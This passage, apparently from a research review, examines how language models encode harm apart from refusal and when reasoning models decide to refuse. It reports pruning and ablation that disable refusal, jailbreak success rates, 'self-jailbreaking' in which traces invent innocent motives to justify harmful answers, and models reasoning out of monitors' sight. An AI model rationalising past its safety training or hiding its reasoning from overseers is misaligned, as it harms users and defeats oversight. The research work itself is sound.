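| Harmful requests it called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests it called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Explanations of why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

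The researchers supplied the opening of the answer for every row except trivia. Without this opening, the pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, and the Qwen model refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions about harm.

After pruning, the models largely lost the ability to write harmful answers but kept much of their ability to recognise harm. Recognition did get worse, and the pruned Llama called about a third of harmless requests harmful. The models could also still produce some harmful content. When the researchers both disabled refusal and supplied the opening, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect, and pruning the next-ranked weights had a weaker effect. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples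 restored much of the lost ability, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived.

Orgad and colleagues also removed weights that support refusal, which tests more directly whether recognition and refusal are separate. Qwen2.5-14B went from refusing every harmful request to refusing 4%, and the share of harmful requests that it called harmful fell from 99% to 63%. Llama still called 99% of them harmful, but became much worse at recognising harmless requests as harmless. So removing these weights damaged the judgement of harm in both models, even though the sets of weights for the different abilities hardly overlapped.

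After the weights behind harm detection were removed from Qwen2.5-14B, the model called none of the harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them. The pruning targeted the model's own answers to the yes-or-no question, so it may have removed little more than the ability to reply "yes". If it removed more than that, most of this model's refusals do not depend on recognising harm in a way the model can report. The same test was not possible on Llama, because removing its harm detection also wrecked its general language ability.

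### "The model knew and complied anyway"

These findings invite the claim that a model knew a request was harmful and complied anyway. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Compliance: the model gave a harmful answer.
2. Readability: its activations on that request resembled those for harmful requests.
3. Meaning: the resemblance reflects harm and not something that merely accompanies it.
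4. Timing: the signal was present before the model settled on its answer.
5. Use: the model's own computation draws on the signal when it judges harm.

It is easy to establish that a model complied with a harmful request. Under persona framing, there is also good evidence that a signal of harm can be read before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that signal is close to the one for harmless prompts when the request is disguised as code. When the request is reworded, recognition appears only once the model is writing. For these two attacks, it would be wrong to say that the model knew the request was harmful and decided to comply, because at most it recognised the harm while complying.

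It is harder to tell whether the signal represents harm, because it could partly reflect topic words. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a collection of dangerous instructions and their harmless ones from ordinary chat, so the two sets also differ in vocabulary and style. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, as it would if it partly encoded the topic. However, models often refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, like the one about toxic plants. If the direction tracked only alarming words, it should have grouped these requests with the harmful ones, but their representations at the end of the request were closer to those of harmless requests.

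Models' behaviour suggests that explicit wording still matters a great deal. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, reasoning models responded safely to 100% of harmful requests that were stated outright but only 52% to 60% of those they had to infer, depending on the kind of inference, even with no filler text. The models may have failed to work out the request, or worked it out and failed to recognise its harm. Only measurements at the point where the inference is complete could distinguish these explanations. A cleaner test of the effect of topic words would use pairs of requests that share an alarming word but differ in harm, such as killing a frozen process and killing a neighbour's dog.

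The remaining premise is that the model uses the direction. Without it, a readable direction is not knowledge in any interesting sense. Harm recognition requires only readability and meaning, so a model could recognise harm without using that signal. The best evidence of use comes from the experiment with "Certainly" and "No", in which steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' verdicts. But that experiment used plain requests, and a model might use the signal when asked about harm and ignore it when choosing how to respond. Asking the same question under persona framing would bring the evidence closer to the claim. For some attacks on chat models, it is well supported that the request's harm was still readable when the model complied, but the measurements do not establish that the model knew the request was harmful.

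### From chat models to reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from chat models, but harm recognition seems to carry over to reasoning models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that harmful and harmless requests in GPT-OSS are 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. If the projections are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC is above 0.999. The similarity between harmfulness and refusal was 0.16, close to the value in Llama 2. The harmfulness direction was also largely distinct from general moral content, which makes it less likely that the model was only detecting a moral topic. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) likewise found that steering perceived harmfulness and steering compliance had different effects in the reasoning model s1.1-7B.

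The basis for refusal varies more across models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models. Refusal appeared to draw on information about harm in two of them, GPT-OSS and OLMo, but the evidence was causal only for OLMo. In another model refusal drew on broad moral content, and the fourth could not be classified. Some experiments on reasoning models also mix harm with refusal, as the 2024 direction did. For example, Yang and colleagues computed directions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused, and 100 harmless ones.

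*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured both token positions in that model. The researchers trained a harmfulness probe on the original model and applied the same probe to 15 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 101–104% of its original size in every version. At the end of the template, it fell to 60–70% after fine-tuning on general instructions, but nearly all of it remained after fine-tuning on medical questions. The signal was therefore more stable at the end of the request, as the work on chat models would suggest.

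The experiment can't link the weaker signal to lost refusals, because the instruction-tuned versions almost stopped writing reasoning traces and their answers aren't comparable with the original model's. The original model also complied with 44% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. A reasoning model starts its trace, not its answer, at the end of the template, so it may not have decided to refuse by then.

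## Whether the decision is made before or during the reasoning

If a reasoning model's decision to refuse or comply isn't settled by the end of the template, it must be settled while the model writes the trace or when it starts the answer. Two studies of open models seem to disagree about when this happens. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences whether a model refuses. Ri and colleagues (June 2026) conclude that the outcome is mostly readable from the first token of the trace, and that the rest of the trace "largely serves as post-hoc rationalization". Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so a difference in models can't explain the whole disagreement.

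### Same request, different traces

Models pick their words partly at random, so the same request produces a different trace each time. If a model has decided to refuse before the trace begins, it should refuse regardless of which trace it writes. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five traces per request and five answers per trace. They added 500 borderline requests to their original 1,946, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the originals.

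They compared the standard deviation of all the compliance scores for a request with the standard deviation among answers from the same trace, averaged over the traces. Suppose a model writes two traces for a request and gives four answers from each. If the answers score 0, 0, 0, 0 after one trace and 1, 1, 1, 1 after the other, the overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each trace is 0, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation. If both traces lead to 0, 1, 0, 1, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the choice of trace accounts for none of it.

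| Model | Average score | Spread for the request | Spread within a trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because five scores tend to show less spread than 25 even when the trace has no influence. If each answer to a request independently had a 10% chance of complying in full, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five, a fall of 38%, which is as large as the one for Qwen3-8B. When compliance is very rare, the fall from this effect can reach about 59%. Of the four averages, only the one for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

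The evidence from individual requests is much stronger. For one harmful request to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers from each trace scored the same. If the trace had no influence and each answer were a coin flip, the odds against this pattern would be more than a trillion to one. For this request, the trace clearly determined whether the model refused.

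Yamaguchi and colleagues call such requests "high-variance" and define them as having an overall spread of at least 0.43 and a spread within traces of at most 0.03. They found at least 32 for each model they went on to study. In GPT-OSS-20B, these requests can make up at most about a tenth of the total, because the average spread over all requests was 0.045.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

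Ri and colleagues trained their first-token probe on one trace and one answer for each of 9,250 requests. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 seems to come from scoring harmful and harmless requests separately, since scoring them together gave 0.90 to 0.97. The separate scores are more informative because, on a mixed set, a probe could score higher just by detecting harm. The probe's accuracy in predicting refusal or compliance was 76% to 88%, with the two outcomes weighted equally.

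They also trained probes at 20 positions between the start of the request and the end of the input. The signal was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near the end. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because attention doesn't cover later text, so a position halfway through a request can't use information from the second half.

The harmful requests were unusually hard. Of the 2,500, 2,000 came from a collection designed to get around refusals, because the tested models did too well on most standard sets for the differences between them to show. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27% of the harmful requests. Qwen3-8B complied with 87%, so its early signal mostly predicted compliance.

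A limit that matters more for the disagreement is that the probe can tell requests apart but can't tell which of two traces for the same request will end in a refusal. An activation at the first trace token depends only on the text up to and including that token, and Qwen 3 opens its traces with "Okay" whether or not they end in a refusal. All its traces for one request therefore share the same activation at that point, so the probe must make the same prediction for all of them.

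A high AUROC is therefore compatible with a trace that often matters. Imagine 100 requests, of which a model always refuses 40 and always answers 40. The trace determines the outcome of the other 20, and on the one occasion sampled, ten of them end in refusal. That makes 50 refusals and 50 compliances, or 2,500 pairs. A perfect probe ranks 2,400 pairs correctly. In the other 100, both requests belong to the 20 that depend on the trace, so the probe can only guess and gets half of them right:

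AUROC = (2,400 + 50) / 2,500 = 0.98.

This is higher than any score Ri and colleagues report, even though the trace determines the outcome of a fifth of the requests. Some of the real probe's errors may come from such requests, and others from the probe's shortcomings.

### The signal in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also measured how well activations separate eventual refusals from eventual compliances at each point in the trace. They used a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio,

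*J* = (distance between the group averages)² / (variance within the groups).

If the averages are 4 apart and the variance is 2, *J* is 16 / 2 = 8. If the variance rises to 8 and the averages don't change, *J* falls to 2.

In all four models, *J* was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. The dip could occur even if the models retain a decision throughout, because halfway through, one trace may be about passports and another about card numbers, which raises the variance within both groups.

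The rise at the end may be the same phenomenon as the refusal cliff. If the refusal score drops in traces that end in compliance but stays high in those that end in refusal, the gap between the two groups widens just before the answer.

### Continuation variance

The claim that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the trace rests largely on another measure, called continuation variance. For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces and cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If a share *q* of those answers are refusals, the variance for that prefix is

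4*q*(1 − *q*).

The factor of 4 makes the largest possible value 1.

| Refusals out of eight | *q* | 4*q*(1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Eight coin flips would score 0.875 on average, rather than 1, because they often split unevenly. Every model's measured average was already below 0.2 with only 20% of the trace available, and it fell further as the prefix grew.

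Even with an average that low, the outcome could still be undecided after a minority of prefixes. If one prefix in five left two outcomes equally likely and the rest allowed only one, the average would be 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175.

A bigger problem is that continuation variance can't detect a complete reversal. Suppose the model refuses none of eight times after 20% of a trace and all eight times after the whole of it. The variance is 0 at both points, even though the rest of the trace reversed the outcome. Detecting the change requires comparing the values of *q*. Ri and colleagues also appear to have made the model answer straight from the shortened trace, without finishing its reasoning. If so, the 20% figure measures how consistently the model answers when interrupted there, and is little evidence of how the remaining 80% would have affected the answer.

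### How far the two studies agree

Three invented requests show how the measures relate. In the last column, the model has the complete trace.

| What determines the outcome | Pattern of answers | Spread for the request | Spread within a trace | Continuation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | every answer is a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The trace | half the traces always lead to refusal, half never do | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
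| Chance, after the trace | every trace leads to refusal half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Continuation variance is 0 whether the request or the trace determines the outcome, because the formula never compares different traces for the same request. With complete traces, both studies measure how consistently a fixed trace leads to one answer, and both find that it does so very consistently. This part of the evidence for "rationalization" would therefore also be expected if the decision were made during the reasoning.

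The remaining dispute is over how many requests there are for which the trace determines whether the model refuses. The two studies would probably give different answers anyway, because Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests to get a mix of refusals and compliances. Ri and colleagues collected eight traces per request, which would allow a direct estimate for their own requests by checking whether some of a request's traces lead mostly to refusal and others mostly to compliance.

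### The opening sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 high-variance requests each. They gave the model the request alone, then the request with the first sentence of a trace, then with the first two sentences, and so on. From each starting point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. Unlike the test with shortened traces, this method lets the model continue reasoning and possibly change its decision.

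In the distilled Llama model, the variation among the ten answers dropped sharply within the first few sentences, often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually throughout the trace.

The researchers then tested the opening sentence on its own. They took five openings that the Llama model had written for the same harmful request, used each to start a new trace, and sampled 15 completions. They repeated the test with the same openings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The openings differ little in meaning, but the average compliance scores run from one end of the scale to the other:

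| Opening | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These sentences affected the Qwen model in much the same way, even though it did not write them. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They did not test DeepSeek-R1 or openings written by the Qwen model.

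The opening does not always determine the outcome. Across the six requests for which the paper lists results, the Llama model's average score was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 after 16 of 28 openings. After the other 12, the outcome was still at least partly undecided. The six requests came from the high-variance group, where small differences in the trace were most likely to matter.

One explanation Yamaguchi and colleagues offer for the contrast is that the two models were trained differently. A student model that learns by imitating finished reasoning traces, as the Llama model did, may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B had reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. But the models also differ in size, as the researchers acknowledge, and they were tested on different requests. The published examples for the Llama model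 include plainly harmful requests, such as one for help with identity theft. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are more borderline, such as a request for a social media post against surrogacy. Any model might take longer to decide how to handle borderline requests.

An early turning point in the reasoning also fits the finding that little changes after 20% of the trace. In a 30-sentence trace, the first 20% is six sentences. If the first sentence determines the outcome, the outcome will already be fixed when measurement starts at the sixth sentence, even though it was decided during the reasoning.

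### Changes of stance

Reasoning traces often raise a concern in one sentence and plan an answer in a later one. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the outcome. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, half harmful and half harmless. Three commercial language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. In a check on 436 traces, all three models agreed 64% of the time.

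For every change of stance, the researchers cut the trace just before the change and again after it, and sampled 100 answers from each version. The effect is the change in the refusal rate, counted as positive if it moves in the direction the new stance suggests. If a trace turns towards refusal and the rate rises from 40% to 75%, the effect is +0.35. If the rate falls instead, the effect is negative.

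Only 15% to 34% of traces contained any change of stance, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of the changes happened when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. A model at the high end might write several sentences in favour of complying and still refuse almost every time.

The averages per trace differ between models in a revealing way:

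| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B has the highest share of significant changes because its traces contain far fewer insignificant ones. It has slightly fewer significant changes per trace than the other models, so its high share doesn't show that it decides gradually.

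When a change did have a significant effect, the effect went in the stated direction 87% to 98% of the time, so the text and the outcome are connected in these cases. Such changes are rare, averaging 0.09 to 0.19 per trace, which means at most about one trace in five contains one.

The test probably misses some real effects. When the refusal rate is near 50%, two samples of 100 answers have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points to count as significantly different, so a sentence that moved the rate by ten points would usually be recorded as having no effect. The test also covers only changes of stance, so it leaves out traces that lean towards compliance throughout. In those traces, the first sentence may have determined the outcome, as it did in several examples from the distilled Llama model.

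### Switching thinking off

If the trace were only commentary, removing it should not change the answers. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with the trace and 32 without it, and recorded whether the majority were refusals in each case. The majority stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful, and changed for the rest.

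Some of these changes must be noise, since the majority response to a request that a model refuses about half the time can change by chance. But noise would cause about as many changes in each direction, and within each model most changes went the same way. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

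No model improved consistently on both kinds of request. Ri and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more lenient measure that counted any shift in the right direction and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. They also varied the length of the trace and found that most models complied more after longer reasoning. Forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made little further difference.

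These results are better evidence on the question in the paper's title, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, than on when the decision happens. A trace can change many outcomes without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, for example by making it comply more with everything. The comparison is also imperfect because a model that normally reasons before answering is in an unfamiliar situation without its trace, and that alone could change its answers.

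### From "decodable early" to "rationalised afterwards"

The argument that the reasoning trace is a rationalisation rests on two inferences, and both can fail. The first is that the model has already decided by the first token of the trace, because a probe can predict the outcome at that point. The second is that the trace therefore only justifies the decision.

Being able to predict the outcome before the trace begins doesn't show whether a model decides during its reasoning or decides first and writes its reasons afterwards. Suppose a model works exactly as deliberative alignment intends. When a user asks for a forged passport, it recalls the policy on illicit behaviour in its trace, applies it and refuses. When a user asks for a crumble recipe, it finds no policy that applies and answers. If it does this reliably, a probe at the first token could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting whether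 the request is harmful. The model would not have decided yet, though, and it might not refuse if someone replaced the policy reasoning with unrelated text.

Both teams recognise part of this problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model may decide during the trace and still reach the same conclusion every time. Ri and colleagues say that an early signal is not in itself a failure, because some requests are unambiguous. They also base their case for rationalisation on low continuation variance and on changes of stance that had no effect. But continuation variance is equally low when the model decides in an early sentence of the trace.

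The second inference fails if the model decides early but still relies on its reasoning trace when it answers, because the trace helps cause the answer.

A fairer test is to keep the request and the first token the same, change what follows, and see whether the outcome changes. The five openings in the distilled Llama model come close to this. They all begin with the same word, so the model has the same activation at that point, but the average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the openings. For this request, the first token could not have determined the outcome, and a probe there could have detected at most a tendency.

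There is some evidence that the decision is made early when a request is plainly harmful. The distilled Qwen3-8B that Zhou and colleagues tested still gave mostly safe answers when forced to begin with a compliant-sounding opening, though a second mechanism for refusal could also explain this.

The case for rationalisation is strongest in the later part of the trace. Once a model refuses at least 95% of the time, and keeps doing so while its sentences alternate between opposing arguments, those sentences are not making the decision. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about the opening sentences, where the distilled models are often still undecided.

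Difficulty probably explains much of the variation. Ri and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of ordinary reasoning tasks, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues, which found that the final answer is often readable very early on easy questions and much less so on hard ones. Decisions to refuse or answer may work the same way. A request for a forged passport or a crumble recipe would lead to the same outcome with almost any trace. On a borderline request, the model may start out about equally likely to refuse or answer, and a few words at the beginning of the trace can be enough to determine which it does. This account fits both sets of results, but the share of borderline requests depends on the model and on how researchers choose the requests, so neither study can be used to estimate how often the trace determines the outcome in ordinary use.

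### Reasoning that models don't write down

The newest models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes to solve, up from about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. These findings are not about refusal, but if such models can also judge requests silently, a trace without safety reasoning would not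 show that the model had skipped the check.

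## How models recognise harm and comply without an attack

Reasoning models often write in their traces that a request is harmful and then fulfil it, even when the user sends the request without adversarial context. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they can measure an attack's effect. If a model complies with 45% of harmful requests without an attack and 60% with one, the attack has added 15 percentage points.

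This baseline is uncertain even for the two most studied models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1 7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1 8B). Yang and colleagues found that R1 8B refused all 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set. On the same test set, Yin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 32% for R1 8B and 31% for R1 7B, while *First Token Matters* reports 45% and 59%. Differences in how the studies sampled and classified the answers may explain part of the gap. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same study.

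### After harmless training

Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University coined the term "self-jailbreaking" for cases where a model reasons its way past its own safety training without the user prompting it to. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, they tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, while the models they were built from complied with fewer than 5%.

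Developers had trained these models on mathematics, code and science problems, which contain nothing harmful. Some learned by imitating reasoning traces and others by reinforcement learning, so the rise doesn't depend on one training method. The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach searched those examples for phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

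The size of the rise depends partly on the scoring. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and every answer above 1 counted as harmful. A score of 2 covers answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one real detail or some vague guidance. However, in a later experiment on s1.1-7B, about 90% of the answers scored 3, which means they gave an accurate outline with some specific details. The low threshold is therefore probably not the main reason for the result.

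The comparison is also easier to interpret for some models than for others. The s1.1 models started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model that already refused harmful requests. The two R1 models may not have started from chat models with comparable safety training. If so, part of their gap reflects a lack of earlier safety training rather than a loss of it.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled for the starting point by fine-tuning eight open models. Training on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, raised harmful compliance by an average of 5 percentage points. Two other sets of mathematics problems raised it by about 1 point each. To check whether any fine-tuning on such text would have the same effect, the researchers also trained on a version of the data in which the model only had to copy earlier information. Harmful compliance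 fell by 0.05 points.

These effects are far smaller than the jump of at least 55 points in *Self-Jailbreaking*. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it scored 3 or higher, and brief training on school mathematics is much milder than training a chat model to produce long traces. They also found that editing longer training traces to include habits such as seeking confirmation for a first idea raised harmful compliance in all eight models, while removing those habits lowered it in five.

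### Whether the models still recognise harm

Yong and Bach tested whether models could still recognise harm after harmless training. To each StrongREJECT request, they added a question asking whether the request was safe or unsafe. Three reasoning models, including an R1 model based on Llama, answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Every request in the set is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. Adding harmless requests that sound risky would have shown whether the models can tell them from harmful ones. The question also prompts the model to think about safety, which an ordinary request does not.

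The traces offer more direct evidence. In more than 85% of cases of self-jailbreaking, the model wrote that the request was harmful or illegal before it complied. This figure is partly a result of the definition, since the instructions to GPT-5 describe self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model "clearly understands" to be harmful. Still, the models evidently do mention harm without being asked, and in many cases they then justify complying anyway.

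### Invented motives

When a model recognises that a request is harmful but complies anyway, it usually invents an innocent reason for the request. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B first noted that card theft is a serious crime. It then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had not said so, and planned the theft.

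Yong and Bach sorted these excuses into six types. A model may assume that the user means well, that the situation is hypothetical, that it is fictional, or that the purpose is educational. It may also think of a good outcome that helping could have, or speculate that the act is legal where the user lives. In a sample of 100 traces from five models, good intentions, hypothetical situations and good outcomes were among the most common.

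GPT-5 identified the sentences that contained such excuses. To check its accuracy, the researchers labelled 250 traces by hand. GPT-5 found 93.0% of the traces that contained self-jailbreaking, and 93.9% of the traces it flagged did contain it. By GPT-5's labels, self-jailbreaking accompanied only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

A model that writes an excuse for complying may still refuse. In a version of s1.1-7B trained with some safety examples, about 37% of the safe answers followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking.

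### What an excuse changes inside the model

Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's activations along two directions to see what these sentences do. They computed both directions from its parent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs of opposite system prompts. For the compliance direction, they instructed the model to help with everything in one prompt and to refuse everything in the other. For the perceived harmfulness direction, the prompts controlled whether the model called a request safe or unsafe.

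This design improves on comparing harmful requests with harmless ones because both sides use the same pool of questions, so the direction can't simply reflect alarming words. However, a model instructed to call a request unsafe may not represent it as harmful, so the direction could partly reflect the verdict the model is about to give.

The researchers then took 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking. They stopped the model at the excuse and had it write that sentence again until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. For both versions, they measured how far the activations moved along each direction:

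| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six types of excuse had effects in the same directions. Assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1), and speculating about the law lowered it least (−1.9).

The experiment gives good evidence that the excuses shift these two signals, but it doesn't show that the excuses change the answer, because it compares only projections. The researchers could have tested this by letting the model finish its response from each version of the sentence and counting the refusals. Their sentence-by-sentence example, from a single trace, is also hard to interpret. They describe its harmfulness value as both decreasing and becoming less negative, which are opposite changes.

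s1.1-7B also leaned towards compliance before it had written anything. At the last token of the prompt, its activations projected positively onto the compliance direction, while those of its parent model projected strongly negatively. The excuse may therefore be partly a result of the model's readiness to comply. The replacement test suggests that it then adds to that readiness.

### Steering perceived harmfulness back up

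If a model complies because an excuse lowers perceived harmfulness, raising perceived harmfulness again should make the model refuse. Yong and Bach tested this by adding the perceived harmfulness direction at every layer, starting just after the excuse. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 for harmfulness. The model refused more often as they increased the steering strength.

They also tried to undo the measured loss layer by layer. If the projection at a layer was −0.8, they added the direction with a strength of 0.8, scaled down by a factor of ten so that the model still wrote fluently. In the published example, the user asks for help with a website that promotes hate crimes. Without steering, s1.1-7B writes that the user may be a student and gives instructions, but with steering it writes that the user may be planning something illegal, and it refuses.

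This shows that a model can still refuse after it has written an excuse. It is weaker evidence that the loss of perceived harmfulness caused the compliance, since steering against the compliance direction also produced more refusals. Either kind of steering may simply make the model more inclined to refuse. The researchers did not report how the steered model treats harmless requests, which matters because adding a harm direction to the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, as described earlier, also made it refuse many harmless prompts.

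### Three stages of a trace

Yong and Bach looked for individual sentences, while Mao and colleagues used their three stages (risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy) to separate two kinds of failure. In "harm misidentification", the model shows no awareness of the risk in the first stage. In their version of self-jailbreaking, the model identifies the risk in the first stage but overrides that judgement in the second.

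The researchers ran 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak through several models. Self-jailbreaking accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from the full DeepSeek-R1. These figures may not purely reflect behaviour without an attack, because the researchers describe WildJailbreak's evaluation set as made up of jailbreak prompts, so some of the requests probably came with adversarial context.

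The second stage went wrong in three ways, in similar proportions across DeepSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from it, and three sizes of Qwen3:

- In 57% to 59% of cases, the model decided that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable.
- In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent.
- In 2% to 5%, it lost its way in faulty or contradictory logic.

Human experts largely agreed with the automated labels, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89, and judged more than 90% of the divisions into stages correct. Still, some of the published examples are doubtful. One "innocent reinterpretation" concerns a user who wants to start a political debate under a non-political post, something many people would not call harmful.

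The most common failure in this analysis, a harmful answer with a warning, has no category of its own in *Self-Jailbreaking*. The difference matters because the excuses may leave harm recognition in different states. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful behaviour in traces, separates three patterns that are easy to confuse. Applied to the request for a forged passport, they would look like this:

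| Pattern | What the model concludes | Harm recognition one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | forgery is harmful and it ought to refuse, but it will help | intact |
| Reframing | the user is writing a novel, so there is no harm | lowered |
| Adding a disclaimer | forgery is harmful, but a warning is enough | intact |

Yong and Bach measured lower perceived harmfulness, as one would expect from reframing. Nobody has shown that perceived harmfulness also falls when a model adds a warning. If harm recognition stays intact in those cases, raising it further might do little, because the model already treats the request as harmful and a warning as sufficient.

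Comparing answers with thinking on and off gives a rough estimate of how much the reasoning trace adds to harmful compliance. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests that Mao and colleagues used with thinking on, and 31% with thinking off. Yan and colleagues found a larger gap on another test set, 23% against 8%. Part of this increase may occur because thinking makes models more compliant in general, rather than because they override their own judgement of harm. Ri and colleagues found that thinking also makes Qwen3-8B more compliant with harmless requests.

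### The refusal cliff

Studies of traces can show that a model stopped arguing for refusal, but not where its refusal signal weakened. Yin and colleagues used the probe that revealed the refusal cliff to look for that point. In poorly aligned models, including R1 7B and R1 8B, the probe's score rose gradually to a plateau, then fell at the tokens that close the trace. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family.

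The closing tokens contain no argument about the request, so any information about refusal has to reach them through attention to earlier text. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning trace short and made the model answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

A few attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the probe's score, and the researchers called them refusal suppression heads. Setting the output of about 3% of heads to zero, which would be roughly 30 heads in R1 8B, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

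The two R1 models started at 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench, so this removed at least two thirds of their harmful answers, a large effect for so few heads. But the two reported measures, the probe's score and the attack success rate, don't show whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests.

It is also unclear whether the ablation worked by removing the drop. The ablation formula scales a head's output at every position, not just at the closing tokens. Ablating the heads may therefore have changed the model's trace, which could have led to the refusal. Ablating them only at the closing tokens, with the trace unchanged, would distinguish between these explanations.

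### Onset refusal collapse

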